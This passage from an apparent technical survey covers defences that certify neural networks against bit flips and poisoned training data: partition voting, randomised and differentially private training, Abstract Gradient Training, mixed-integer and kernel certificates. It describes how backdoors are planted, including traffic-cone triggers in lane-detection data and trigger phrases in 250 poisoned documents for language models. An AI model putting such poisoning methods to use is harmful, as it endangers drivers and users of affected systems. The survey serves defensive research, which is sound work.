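| Gao and colleagues, checksums | yes, simulated | no | no | 12% more time |

Rahaman and Bhunia assumed that the code corrects every flip in a protected bit. An attacker who could put more than 12 errors into one codeword would break that assumption.

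Attackers who tried to keep the monitored statistics normal evaded the monitor in up to 5.8% of cases. A better attack than those tested might evade it more often.

The tests in *SANAI* included an attacker who knew which weights shared a codeword. On a small language model, this attacker needed about 600 errors to do the damage that 26 bit flips did without protection. When a secret key determined how weights were grouped, the code repaired every attack of up to 1,300 errors. An attacker who also has the key can overload codewords again, so the designer has to protect the key too.

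## How can voting or added randomness protect a prediction from poisoned training data?

Protections against hardware faults also preserve any backdoor that an attacker planted through the training data. A guarantee against poisoned data has to cover the training itself and hold even when nobody knows which examples are bad.

### How little poison is enough

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, planted a backdoor in four networks that find lane boundaries in camera images. The trigger was a pair of traffic cones, one upright and one on its side, close to the boundary of the next lane. They added the cones to 20 of 3,626 training images and redrew a lane boundary in each so that it pointed the wrong way. When the cones appeared in a test image, the direction of travel was wrong by an average of 16 to 25 degrees, depending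 on the network. Without the cones, the networks were about as accurate as unpoisoned ones, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. In a road test of a second version of the attack, a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right turn as a left turn and hit roadside trees.

That second version needs no visibly wrong labels. Developers usually shrink images before training. Han and colleagues altered some images so that each one becomes a picture of a different road, with cones, when shrunk. A reviewer who checks the full-size image sees an ordinary road with the correct label.

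Later triggers are harder to notice. Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, used an image generator to blend mud or a cone into the scene. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack's average success rate on motorway images was 81% to 95%, depending on the network. On 100 images of real cones on closed roads, it was 57%. Retraining one poisoned network on clean images reduced the success rate only from 74% to 64%.

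Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

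The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, but this difference hardly affected the attack. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The percentage of poisoned data is therefore a poor measure of the threat, and most certificates count examples instead.

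Most defences look for suspicious examples or try to remove a backdoor after training. *The Last Line of Defense*, by Abad, Krček and colleagues, reviews 183 papers on backdoor defences published from 2018 to 2025. Researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they had almost never tested defences against an attacker who knew the defence. STRIP, the technique that EASA mentions, compares predicted classes, so it doesn't work for lane detectors, which output positions.

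### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, avoid having to find the bad examples. Their method has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by k and uses the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Developers train one model on each part, without using any of the others.
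3. In operation, every model classifies the input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes only one part of the data, and so affects at most one model, if the rule that assigns examples to parts depends only on the example itself. If developers assigned examples in order of arrival, one insertion would move all the later examples to different parts and could affect every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that the training procedure uses.

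Suppose 51 models vote 31 to 20. At worst, each example that an attacker inserts moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Five insertions can narrow the vote to 26 to 25 without changing the prediction, but a sixth could reverse it. The certified radius is half the lead, rounded down, after subtracting one vote from the lead if the runner-up would win a tie.

Altering an existing example amounts to deleting it and inserting a new one. The new pixel values may have a different sum, which can move the example to a different part, so one alteration can affect two models. The same 31 to 20 vote therefore withstands five insertions but only two alterations. If the attacker can change only labels, and the rule ignores labels, each example stays in its part and the vote withstands five changes.

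The guarantee also covers data that may already contain poison. If up to five of the examples are planted, removing them would change at most five models, so training on the clean data would have led to the same decision.

This reasoning also applies to backdoors. If the models vote 31 to 20 on an image that contains the attacker's cones, five planted examples cannot have decided the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives one condition, that the trigger must not fool models trained on clean data. Because the votes are available for every input, a deployed system can also switch to a safe fallback whenever the lead is too small.

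Like other certificates, this one protects wrong predictions as well as correct ones, so it would protect a misread speed limit that 31 of the 51 models voted for.

Counting examples is less helpful against a dishonest supplier. Han and colleagues note that carmakers often pay outside firms to label their images, and such a firm could mislabel thousands. A developer could put all the data from one supplier into the same part. Each supplier could then affect only one model, but each model would learn from less varied data.

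Lane detectors output positions rather than classes, so the median of several models' outputs can replace the majority vote. If 51 models each estimate the position of a lane boundary and an attacker controls five of them, the median stays between the 21st and 31st of the original estimates, sorted by position. The more closely the models agree, the less the attacker can shift the median.

### Accuracy falls as the parts shrink

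The certified radius cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a large radius requires splitting the training data into many parts, which leaves each model fewer examples to learn from. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on handwritten digits, small photographs and German traffic signs. The median radius in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%.

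| Data | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
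| Traffic signs | 50 | 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

Digits are so easy to classify that 20 examples per model are enough for a useful vote. There are 43 kinds of traffic sign, so with 100 parts each model trains on about nine examples of each, and the median radius falls from 20 to 4. The better radius, 20, covers only ten altered images in a training set of 39,209. The attack on lane detectors altered 20 images in a set less than a tenth of that size.

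The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels have to be divided among the models. Levine and Feizi trained one shared network to extract features from the unlabelled images, then trained a small classifier on each part of the labelled data. With 400 parts, the vote on traffic signs was 96% accurate and had a median radius of 176 flipped labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 parts gave 89% accuracy and a median radius of 392.

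These figures assume that the images are trustworthy. The attack with shrinking images violates that assumption because it changes the images but not the labels. Poison in the shared network would also reach every voter.

### Larger radii from the same data

The basic certificate assumes that every planted example does the greatest possible damage. Later methods show that an attacker can't always achieve this.

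*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduces Finite Aggregation, which cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models, so their training sets overlap. Suppose there are 153 models instead of 51, each example reaches three of them, and the vote is 93 to 60. If every example could switch three votes from the winner to the runner-up, each would reduce the lead of 33 by six, and the radius would still be five. But each example reaches a fixed group of models, some of which may already vote for the runner-up. If no group contains more than two of the winner's votes, each example reduces the lead by at most four, and the radius rises to eight.

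Rezaei and colleagues (2023) add a run-off between the two leading classes. An ordinary vote of 24, 17 and 10 withstands three insertions. In a run-off, the ten models that chose the third class choose between the other two. If eight of them prefer the leader, the result is 32 to 19, which six changed models cannot reverse. The certificate must also cover an attacker who brings a different class into the run-off and wins there, so the final radius may be smaller than six.

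*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) describes EnsembleCert, a method for flipped labels that calculates how many flips each model can withstand instead of assuming that one flip is enough to change its vote. In the vote of 31 to 20, an attacker has to change six models' votes. If the six easiest models to change need 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 and 8 flips, the attack takes 35 flips, and the certified radius is 34 instead of five. With more than two classes, the attacker can also move a vote to a third class, which takes a vote from the winner without giving it to the runner-up. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is then a form of the knapsack problem, and the time to solve it grows only with the square of the number of parts.

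With 10 parts, this gave a median radius of 219 flips on CIFAR-10, where the basic certificate could never exceed five. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173. On digits, 12 parts gave 356 flips and 1,200 parts gave 82. Splitting the data more finely therefore made these ensembles less robust, because the predictions of a model trained on a handful of examples are easy to change. In several experiments, a single model trained on all the data had a higher certified accuracy than the ensemble.

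The comparison holds for one type of model. Levine and Feizi's median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, which comes from different models, is still higher than either figure. The calculation also needs a separate proof for each model, and the main results are for idealised networks of infinite width that use features learned in advance. A real network's output approaches the idealised one as the network gets wider, so the radius is an approximation for any real network.

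### Certificates from random training

A developer can also make training random, repeat it many times and let the resulting models vote. Poison can then reverse the decision only by changing how often each class wins. One inequality, which comes from research on privacy, limits that change:

p′ ≤ e^ε × p + δ

Here p is the probability of an outcome, such as a vote for a particular class, when the models learn from the data at hand, and p′ is the probability of that outcome after an attacker has changed up to R examples. The attacker can multiply the probability by at most e^ε and add at most δ to the result. Both ε and δ depend on R and on how the developer randomises the training.

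**Random subsets.** In bagging, each model learns from a random sample of the data. A changed example affects only the models whose sample includes it, so ε is zero and δ is the chance of drawing at least one changed example. If each model learns from 100 of 50,000 examples, it has a 0.2% chance of including any given example, and at most a 10% chance of including at least one of 50 changed examples. Suppose the leading class wins 60% of the votes and the runner-up 35%. After the attack, the leader still has at least 50% and the runner-up at most 45%, so the decision is safe against 50 changed examples.

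The certificate for partition voting follows from the same inequality. If someone picks one of 51 parts at random, R insertions affect the chosen part with a probability of at most R/51. A lead of 11/51 is more than twice R/51 as long as R is five or less, the radius found above. Partition voting gives an exact certificate because it counts every vote, while bagging gives a probabilistic one because the developer has to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of models. According to Levine and Feizi, the bagging certificates that Jia and colleagues published in 2020 also had smaller median radii than partition voting on digits and CIFAR-10.

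**Random labels.** Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) flip training labels at random, much as bits are flipped in the noise certificates for stored weights. If there are two classes and the noise flips each label with a probability of 40%, an attacker who changes one label can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 60/40, or 1.5. For R labels, e^ε is 1.5^R and δ is zero. If 1% of the votes go to the other class, an attacker who changes nine labels can raise that share to at most 38%, so the leading class still wins. Changing ten could raise it to 58%, which is enough to change the prediction.

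It would take about 690 training runs, all voting for the same class, to show with 99.9% confidence that the class wins at least 99% of the votes. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers, whose average result they can calculate directly. Training on so many wrong labels also reduces accuracy. Levine and Feizi report that the accuracy is below 60% on handwritten digits and that the median radius is 175 flips on CIFAR-10.

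Weber and colleagues (2020) add random noise to every training image to protect against backdoors. Their certificate holds as long as the total change across the training set stays within a given radius, regardless of how many images are changed. On a set of 13,007 digits, the largest radius they reported was equivalent to two pixels, which is far too small to cover a visible trigger in even one image.

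**Differential privacy.** Privacy researchers use the inequality to ensure that nobody can tell from a trained model whether a particular person's record was in the data. A procedure with this property limits the influence of every example, including a poisoned one. The usual method, DP-SGD, draws a random batch of examples at each training step, limits how strongly each example can change the weights, and adds noise to the combined change.

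Earlier certificates of this type summarised a training procedure by a single pair of values for ε and δ, or by a similarly coarse measure. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the smallest possible δ for every value of ε, which keeps information that a single pair loses. It chooses one pair to give the tightest limit on how far the leading class can fall and another to give the tightest limit on how far the runner-up can rise, then certifies the prediction if the leading class stays ahead. The paper proves that no certificate for DP-SGD can do better without using information about the network's internals.

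The full list of pairs also lets a developer combine different kinds of randomness, such as training with DP-SGD or partition voting and then adding noise to each input in operation. The resulting certificate covers an attacker who changes both the training data and the input, as in a backdoor attack. Experiments on digits and CIFAR-10 certified more images than an earlier analysis of DP-SGD by Liu and colleagues (2023). That analysis had also failed to account for the fact that changing more examples can have a larger effect on a training step.

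The combined certificate covers only small changes to the input. In one experiment on digits, the limit was 0.2, equivalent to changing one pixel by a fifth of its range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A faint pattern might stay within such a limit, but a pair of traffic cones would exceed it. Partition voting alone has no such limit, as long as the trigger doesn't fool clean models.

### A conjectured limit on every defence

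The gap between 509 digits and nine photographs may be due more to the task than to the defence. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) conjectures that if even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then any defence trained on N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. This limit is stated up to a constant factor, so the conjecture describes how the limit grows rather than giving an exact number.

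If a learner needs at least n examples for a task and one in n is poisoned, a typical selection of n examples contains a poisoned one. With 50,000 training examples, a task that needs 1,000 could tolerate around 50 poisoned ones, and a task that needs 50 could tolerate around 1,000. Tolerance is therefore lowest for tasks that need a lot of data, which probably include most camera tasks in cars and aircraft.

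Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simplified tasks. In the easiest, the learner can already sort the inputs into the right groups and needs the labels only to name each group. Even then, if an attacker swaps the labels of two traffic signs on half the images of each, no method can tell from the labels which sign is which. With an average of about 900 images per sign, this takes about 900 wrong labels, around five times the median radius of 176.

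Levine and Feizi studied a task close to this simplified one, distinguishing handwritten ones from sevens. They certified every correctly classified image against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007, or about 46%.

If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model learns as efficiently as possible. Achieving a larger radius then requires models that can learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each model extra, slightly modified copies of its training images. This doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

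In ordinary language-model training, 20 times as much clean text did not weaken the effect of 250 poisoned documents. More data can help with voting, however. If the parts stay the same size, doubling the data doubles the number of models and roughly doubles the radius.

The limit applies to an attacker who knows what the clean data look like, can both add and remove examples, and wants to change the decision on one chosen input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the limit overstates the danger from attackers who want to lower overall accuracy, because the same poison may not work on many inputs at once. Certified accuracy is pessimistic in the same way, because it assumes the attacker can use a different set of poisoned examples for each test image. This pessimism is appropriate for a safety-critical system, where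 a single wrong decision can cause harm.

### The cost in training and operation

Training many small models can take less compute than one might expect, because each one is trained on little data. On one GPU, Levine and Feizi needed about 75 minutes in total for 50 CIFAR-10 models, five hours for 1,000, and 13.5 hours for 3,000 digit-recognition models. Developers can also train the models in parallel. Methods that randomise the whole data set need more compute, because every voting model needs a full training run. DP-SGD certificates require many such runs, though all of them happen before the system enters service.

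The extra computation in operation is harder to avoid, because every input has to pass through every model. Fifty voters need about 50 times the calculations of a single network of the same size, compared with three times for triple redundancy. Sharing most of the network between the voters removes nearly all of this extra computation, but the certificate then holds only if the data used to train the shared part are clean.

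For large language models, the main obstacle is the amount of data. To withstand 250 inserted documents, the winning answer needs a lead of at least 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all give the same answer. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion word fragments. Dividing these among 500 models leaves 520 million for each, enough to train a model with 26 million parameters at the ratio of fragments to parameters that Souly and colleagues used.

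## Can ordinary training be proved safe against poisoned data?

Voting and added noise protect a prediction by changing how developers train and run the network. A manufacturer that has one conventionally trained network, and whose onboard hardware can't hold 50 networks, needs a proof about the training run it used. Such a proof sets bounds that contain every set of weights the run could have produced from any data set the attacker could have created. If the network makes the same decision with all those weights, no poisoning within the attacker's assumed limits can have changed that decision.

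The enclosure may also contain weights that no attack could produce, so the method is sound but incomplete. Whether the certificate is useful depends on how much larger the enclosure is than the true set.

### Abstract Gradient Training

Most networks learn by gradient descent. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which gives how fast the error on that example would rise as each weight increased. The program averages the gradients, multiplies the average by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the product from the weights.

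Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, follow the same procedure with a lower and an upper limit for every weight:

1. Both limits begin at the weight's starting value, which an attacker who controls only the data can't change.
2. For each example in the batch, the method computes limits on the gradient that hold for all weights currently possible. It uses interval bound propagation, or a version of CROWN, forwards through the network and intervals on the way back.
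3. For each weight, it adds the worst effect that n poisoned examples could have on the average gradient.
4. It updates the lower limit with the highest possible average gradient and the upper limit with the lowest.
5. It moves on to the next batch with the new, wider limits.

A model with a single weight w, which predicts y as w × x, illustrates the calculation. It has four training examples, two with x = 1 and y = 1 and two with x = 2 and y = 2, so w should end up at 1. Training starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. The error is half the squared difference between prediction and label, so the gradient for each example is x × (w × x − y). The four gradients are −1, −1, −4 and −4, which average −2.5, so the first step raises w to 0.25.

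If an attacker can change one label by up to 0.5, that example's gradient changes by up to 0.5 if x is 1, and by up to 1 if x is 2. The average gradient can therefore shift by at most 1/4, to between −2.75 and −2.25, and w ends the step between 0.225 and 0.275.

In the second step, each gradient has a range because w does, from −0.775 to −0.725 for x = 1 and from −3.1 to −2.9 for x = 2. The four gradients add up to between −7.75 and −7.25, and a poisoned label widens that range to between −8.75 and −6.25. The new lower limit on w is 0.225 + 0.1 × 6.25/4, or about 0.381, and the upper limit is about 0.494.

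Suppose the system acts when the prediction exceeds 0.5. For an input of 2, the prediction after two steps lies between 0.76 and 0.99, so the decision to act is certified.

### Why the limits widen

Further training makes the model better and the certificate worse:

| Steps | Weight without poison | Computed limits | Weights an attacker can really cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.225 to 0.275 | 0.225 to 0.275 |
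| 2 | 0.44 | 0.381 to 0.494 | 0.394 to 0.481 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.11 to 1.78 | 0.85 to 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −7.6 to 9.6 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

After ten steps, the computed limits allow a prediction as low as 0.22 for the input 2, so the certificate is lost. The lowest prediction an attacker could actually cause is 1.70.

The subtraction in step 4 causes the problem. In real training, a weight that is too high has a higher gradient, which pulls it back down. Intervals don't record that the weight and its gradient depend on the same w, so the lower limit combines the lowest weight with the gradient of the highest. The widths of the two ranges add up, so the new range can never be narrower than the old one. In this example the width grows by 25% per step, plus whatever the new poison adds. Even 1% growth per step would multiply an early error by about 10^43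 over 10,000 steps.

The limits are looser still for networks with many weights, because step 3 picks the n most harmful examples separately for each weight, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. In the experiments of Sosnin and colleagues, wider networks and deeper networks both had looser limits.

Large batches help because each poisoned example has less effect on the average gradient. With 400 examples in the same proportions instead of four, one altered label shifts the average gradient by at most 0.0025, and all the widths in the table shrink by a factor of 100. The widths still grow at the same rate, so useful certificates tend to need large batches and few steps. For handwritten digits, Sosnin and colleagues put all 60,000 images in one batch and trained for three updates.

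If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, step 3 has no finite answer, because one example with an enormous label could move the average by any amount. Developers then have to clip the gradients, replacing values above a chosen limit κ with κ and values below −κ with −κ. For a batch of b examples of which the attacker replaces up to n, the average gradient is at most

(sum of the b − n largest upper limits + n × κ)/b

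and a matching formula gives the minimum. With κ = 4, clipping changes nothing in the first step of the example, and one replaced example leaves w between 0.05 and 0.325. With κ = 1, the range shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.1, but the unpoisoned weight also reaches only 0.1 instead of 0.25. Clipping is a common technique, but it does mean that the training is no longer quite what the developer would otherwise have used.

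The certificate applies only to a training run with particular starting weights, order of examples and settings. Although the calculation allows n poisoned examples in every batch, a developer can claim protection against only n in the whole data set, because an attacker might get them all into the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that if the attacker can't influence the order, a developer could shuffle the data and claim protection that holds with high probability against more poisoned examples.

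The method can also bound the effect of removing examples, and these bounds are the tightest because removal adds no invented data. Sosnin and colleagues intend them for cases where people ask a company to delete their records. A manufacturer that discovers faulty training examples after delivery could use the same certificates to find out which decisions would stay the same if the model were retrained without them.

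### Retinal scans and steering angles

Sosnin and colleagues compared Abstract Gradient Training with partition voting as defenses against flipped labels on images of digits. They first reduced each image to 32 numbers, which is safe if only the labels can be poisoned. Voting certified more images at every number of flips, but it needed 3,000 models and many hours of training, whereas Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

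Two of their other experiments are closer to safety-critical use. In the first, a network classifies retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They trained it without scans showing drusen, the rarest abnormality, and then retrained only the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. They assumed that the drusen scans might be poisoned and that the earlier training data was clean. With no poison, retraining improved accuracy. Some of this improvement was still guaranteed as long as fewer than about 600 of the 3,000 drusen scans in a batch could be mislabeled.

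Backdoors were much harder to rule out, because the certificate must also cover a trigger in the scan. Even with clean training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when each pixel was allowed to change by 0.009 in operation. A trigger that a person could easily see changes pixels by far more than that.

The second experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then retrained the final layers on a sixth video that had difficult lighting and labels that might be poisoned. The method bounded the predicted angle when up to 300 labels in a batch of 10,000 were wrong by up to 0.01, which is about half a degree if the angles are in radians. Such a certificate covers small measurement errors and attackers who change labels only slightly, but it would not cover Han and colleagues' attack on lane detectors,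 which redrew whole lane boundaries.

Certification added little time in the steering experiment, raising the time per update from 42 seconds to 53. For the retinal scans, it took 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10, almost ten times as long as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues' figure of less than twice the ordinary training time is therefore typical but not universal.

### Exact calculation of a single step

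*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) avoids the faulty subtraction by writing one whole training step as a set of equations and inequalities, in which the data, old weights, gradients and new weights are all unknowns. A solver then finds the lowest and highest values each new weight can take. The problem is a mixed-integer bilinear program because the equations contain products of unknowns, such as weight times input, and a binary unknown for each ReLU.

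Because the same w appears in both the weight and the gradient, the solver accounts for a high weight being pulled back. For the one-weight model, this method gives exactly the last column of the table above. With several weights it is not exact, because after each step it keeps a separate range for each weight but does not record which combinations were possible.

The ranges can now shrink as well as grow. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this keeps training stable, but their argument assumes that the error function is convex, with a single valley, and the error functions of neural networks generally aren't. They saw no ranges grow uncontrollably in their experiments.

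The benefit shows up when the permitted changes are large. On an artificial task with two inputs, every training value could change by up to ε:

| Method | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.0001 | Certified accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Time per pass through the data, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullCert (intervals only) | 83.9% | 71.5% | 0.01 s |
| Abstract Gradient Training | 83.8% | 69.0% | 0.04 s |
| MIBP-Cert | 83.3% | 81.4% | 19 s |

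Lorenz and colleagues also tested MIBP-Cert on two small medical data sets. One had 369 training records, each with 30 measurements from a breast tumour. When each standardised value could be off by up to 0.001, MIBP-Cert certified the correct diagnosis for 94% of test cases, compared with 83% for intervals. At 0.01, the figures were 51% and 38%.

The other data set is a survey of adults over 50, used to predict how often they see a doctor. Some people had not answered the questions on mental health. The method let each missing answer take any valid value and showed that 98.6% of test predictions, all but one of about 71, would stay the same. If people had overstated their mental health by one grade, 91.5% of predictions would stay the same. Neither case involves an attacker, and an ordinary distance limit would describe both badly. The model was right only 56.3% of the time, so these certificates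 mostly show that its predictions, right or wrong, don't depend on the doubtful answers.

The networks had about 20 hidden neurons. On the artificial task, going from 102 parameters to 152 raised the time for one pass from 5 seconds to 28. Large batches help Abstract Gradient Training but slow this method down, because every example adds its own yes-or-no unknowns. In one test with large permitted changes, the solver explored 36 branches for batches of 10 and 174,552 for batches of 100.

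### Exact calculation of the whole run

A solver can also treat several training steps, or all of them, as one problem. Sosnin and colleagues compared the options on a classifier with 10 parameters, 128 training points and 14 steps, where an attacker could flip one label. The width here is the sum over all ten parameters:

| Method | Total width of the weight ranges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 340 | 2 seconds |
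| Linear approximation, whole run | 208 | 3 minutes |
| Exact, one step at a time | 199 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, whole run | 15 | 54 minutes |

Solving each training step exactly removes less than half of the width of the bounds. Most of the rest comes from discarding, between steps, information about how the weights depend on one another and on which label was flipped. When the whole training run was solved as one problem, every bound was tight, meaning that some label flip reached it.

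Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, also include the test in the problem given to the solver. The solver searches directly for the data changes that cause the most errors on a given set of test inputs, so no enclosure of the weights is needed. As it runs, it tracks the damage done by the best attack found so far and a proven upper limit on the damage of any attack. When the two are equal, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

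This makes the method both sound and complete for a given training run, but it takes a lot of computation. All the models in the experiments were linear, with a single layer and no ReLU. On 100 artificial data points, the solver proved the worst case within an hour only for up to five flipped labels. There are about four million ways to flip up to four labels out of 100, few enough for a computer to retrain such a small model for each one. The solver therefore handled only about one more flip than brute force could. Its main advantage is with altered measurements, which brute force can't test exhaustively because they can take infinitely many values.

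Still, the faster methods can be loose. In every setting of that study, they certified 0% of test inputs, partly because the data sets were so small that each poisoned example had a large effect. The solver also finds real attacks. On records of 320 diabetes patients, it changed 50 labels by up to 0.5 so that the training error kept oscillating instead of settling.

The problem can't yet be solved for larger models because it has a yes-or-no unknown for every ReLU neuron, on every example in a batch, at every training step. A network with 100 of these neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100 examples, would have ten million unknowns.

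### Very wide networks as kernel methods

Another group of certificates doesn't analyze the training steps. The wider a network is, the less each weight has to move during training, and in the limit of infinite width the network behaves like a much simpler model called a kernel method. The kernel is a function that measures how similarly the network treats two inputs. An explicit formula gives the result of training such a model.

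This is useful for certifying predictions against flipped labels. If training minimises the squared error, the kernel method's score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. Suppose five labels, each +1 or −1, contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 to a score of 1.3. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. The most harmful single flip lowers the score to 0.3, and the two most harmful together lower it to −0.5, so the decision is safe against any one flip but not against every pair. Sorting the contributions gives the exact radius, even for thousands of labels.

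ScaLabelCert, Mohgaonkar and colleagues' certificate for single networks against label poisoning, relies on this link between wide networks and kernels. QPCert, by Gosch and colleagues, covers altered inputs, mainly for networks that process graphs, such as documents linked by citations. Changing an input also changes the similarities, so QPCert needs a mixed-integer program. *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) points out that QPCert also requires the user to specify which training examples may be corrupted and by how much.

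Sosnin and colleagues warn that the kernel calculation may be incomplete for a network of ordinary width, but for safety work the larger worry is that it may be unsound. If the kernel method's score is 0.05 after the worst permitted flip, and the real network's score can differ from the kernel's by 0.1, the real decision might reverse. A strict certificate would need a proven limit on that difference for every poisoned data set, not just the clean one.

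A manufacturer could avoid the gap by deploying the kernel method itself. The system would then have to store the training inputs and compare each new input with all of them, which is slow for large data sets.

### Barriers learned from sample runs

Taheri and colleagues borrow barrier functions, which control engineers use to prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state. They treat training as a system that changes over time, with the weights as its state and the training data as its input. A barrier function is negative at the starting state and positive in every unsafe state. If no permitted input can take it from negative to positive, the system stays safe however long it runs.

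If weights above 1.2 are unsafe in the one-weight model, w − 1.2 can serve as the barrier. It starts negative because w starts at 0. In each step, the new weight is at most 0.75 × w + 0.275. If w is no more than 1.2, the new weight is no more than 1.175, so the barrier can't become positive. This argument covers any number of steps, whereas the interval limits pass 1.2 before the tenth step.

Nobody can write down such a function for a real network with many thousands of weights. Taheri and colleagues therefore train the network repeatedly on data poisoned to different degrees, and label each trained network safe or unsafe by how much accuracy it lost on test data. A second neural network learns a barrier function from these runs. The certified radius is the largest change per training image for which the accuracy loss stays below a chosen threshold. The method doesn't require knowing the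 network's structure or the number of poisoned images, and it can also cover inputs altered while the network is in use.

Because the barrier comes from samples, the guarantee is statistical. With a stated confidence, the probability that a new training run violates the barrier conditions is below a stated limit. Even for a finished barrier, showing with 95% confidence that this probability is below 1% takes about 300 new, complete training runs without a violation.

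The guarantee also depends on how the sample runs were poisoned, because the probability applies only to poisonings drawn from the same distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw from it. A rare but very harmful data set could fall within the permitted 1%. Taheri and colleagues describe their guarantee as covering worst-case poisoning, but that seems too strong for a probability over sampled runs. A closely related work has a more cautious title, *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*.

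A limit on lost accuracy is also weaker than a certificate for each decision, and a backdoored model can stay within that limit unless the test inputs include the trigger.

### How much poison the methods cover

| Method | Poisoning | Guarantee | Largest model and data | Certified amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract Gradient Training | limited changes to inputs or labels; replaced examples if gradients are clipped | sound, incomplete | steering network with only its final layers retrained; about 32,000 road images | about 600 wrong labels per 6,000 retinal scans before the certain benefit of retraining is gone |
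| MIBP-Cert | limited changes to every example; missing or misreported answers | sound, incomplete | about 20 hidden neurons; a few hundred medical or survey records | 0.001 on every tumour measurement, with 94% certified accuracy |
| Exact mixed-integer method | limited changes to inputs or labels; replaced examples | sound and complete for one training run | linear models; 320 patient records | worst case proved for up to 5 flipped labels out of 100 |
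| Kernel certificates | limited changes to inputs (QPCert) or flipped labels (ScaLabelCert) | exact at infinite width, approximate otherwise | CIFAR-10 with features learned in advance | median of 219 flipped labels for a vote of ten networks |
| Barrier certificates | limited changes to any number of images | statistical, for overall accuracy | image classifiers for digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | a maximum change per image, set by the accuracy the user is willing to lose |

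The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because they cover different attacks. Partition voting covers an attacker who replaces a few images with anything. Several methods here cover changes to every example, but only small ones. Certificates for small changes suit sensor noise and careless labelling better than sabotage, since someone who can edit a training image has little reason to limit the change to 0.001.

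The two approaches can also be combined. Sosnin and colleagues propose using their limits with voting, and EnsembleCert already does something similar with kernels. This is difficult because each voting model trains on a small part of the data, and the limits from Abstract Gradient Training are loosest on small data sets.

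## What can be guaranteed when false data arrive during operation?

A network with clean training data and fault-free hardware can still give wrong answers if someone feeds it false inputs. Aircraft already receive false data through spoofing, in which an attacker transmits fake satellite signals that make a receiver report the wrong position. According to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*, the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 interference events between January 2023 and September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights were spoofed in a single month.

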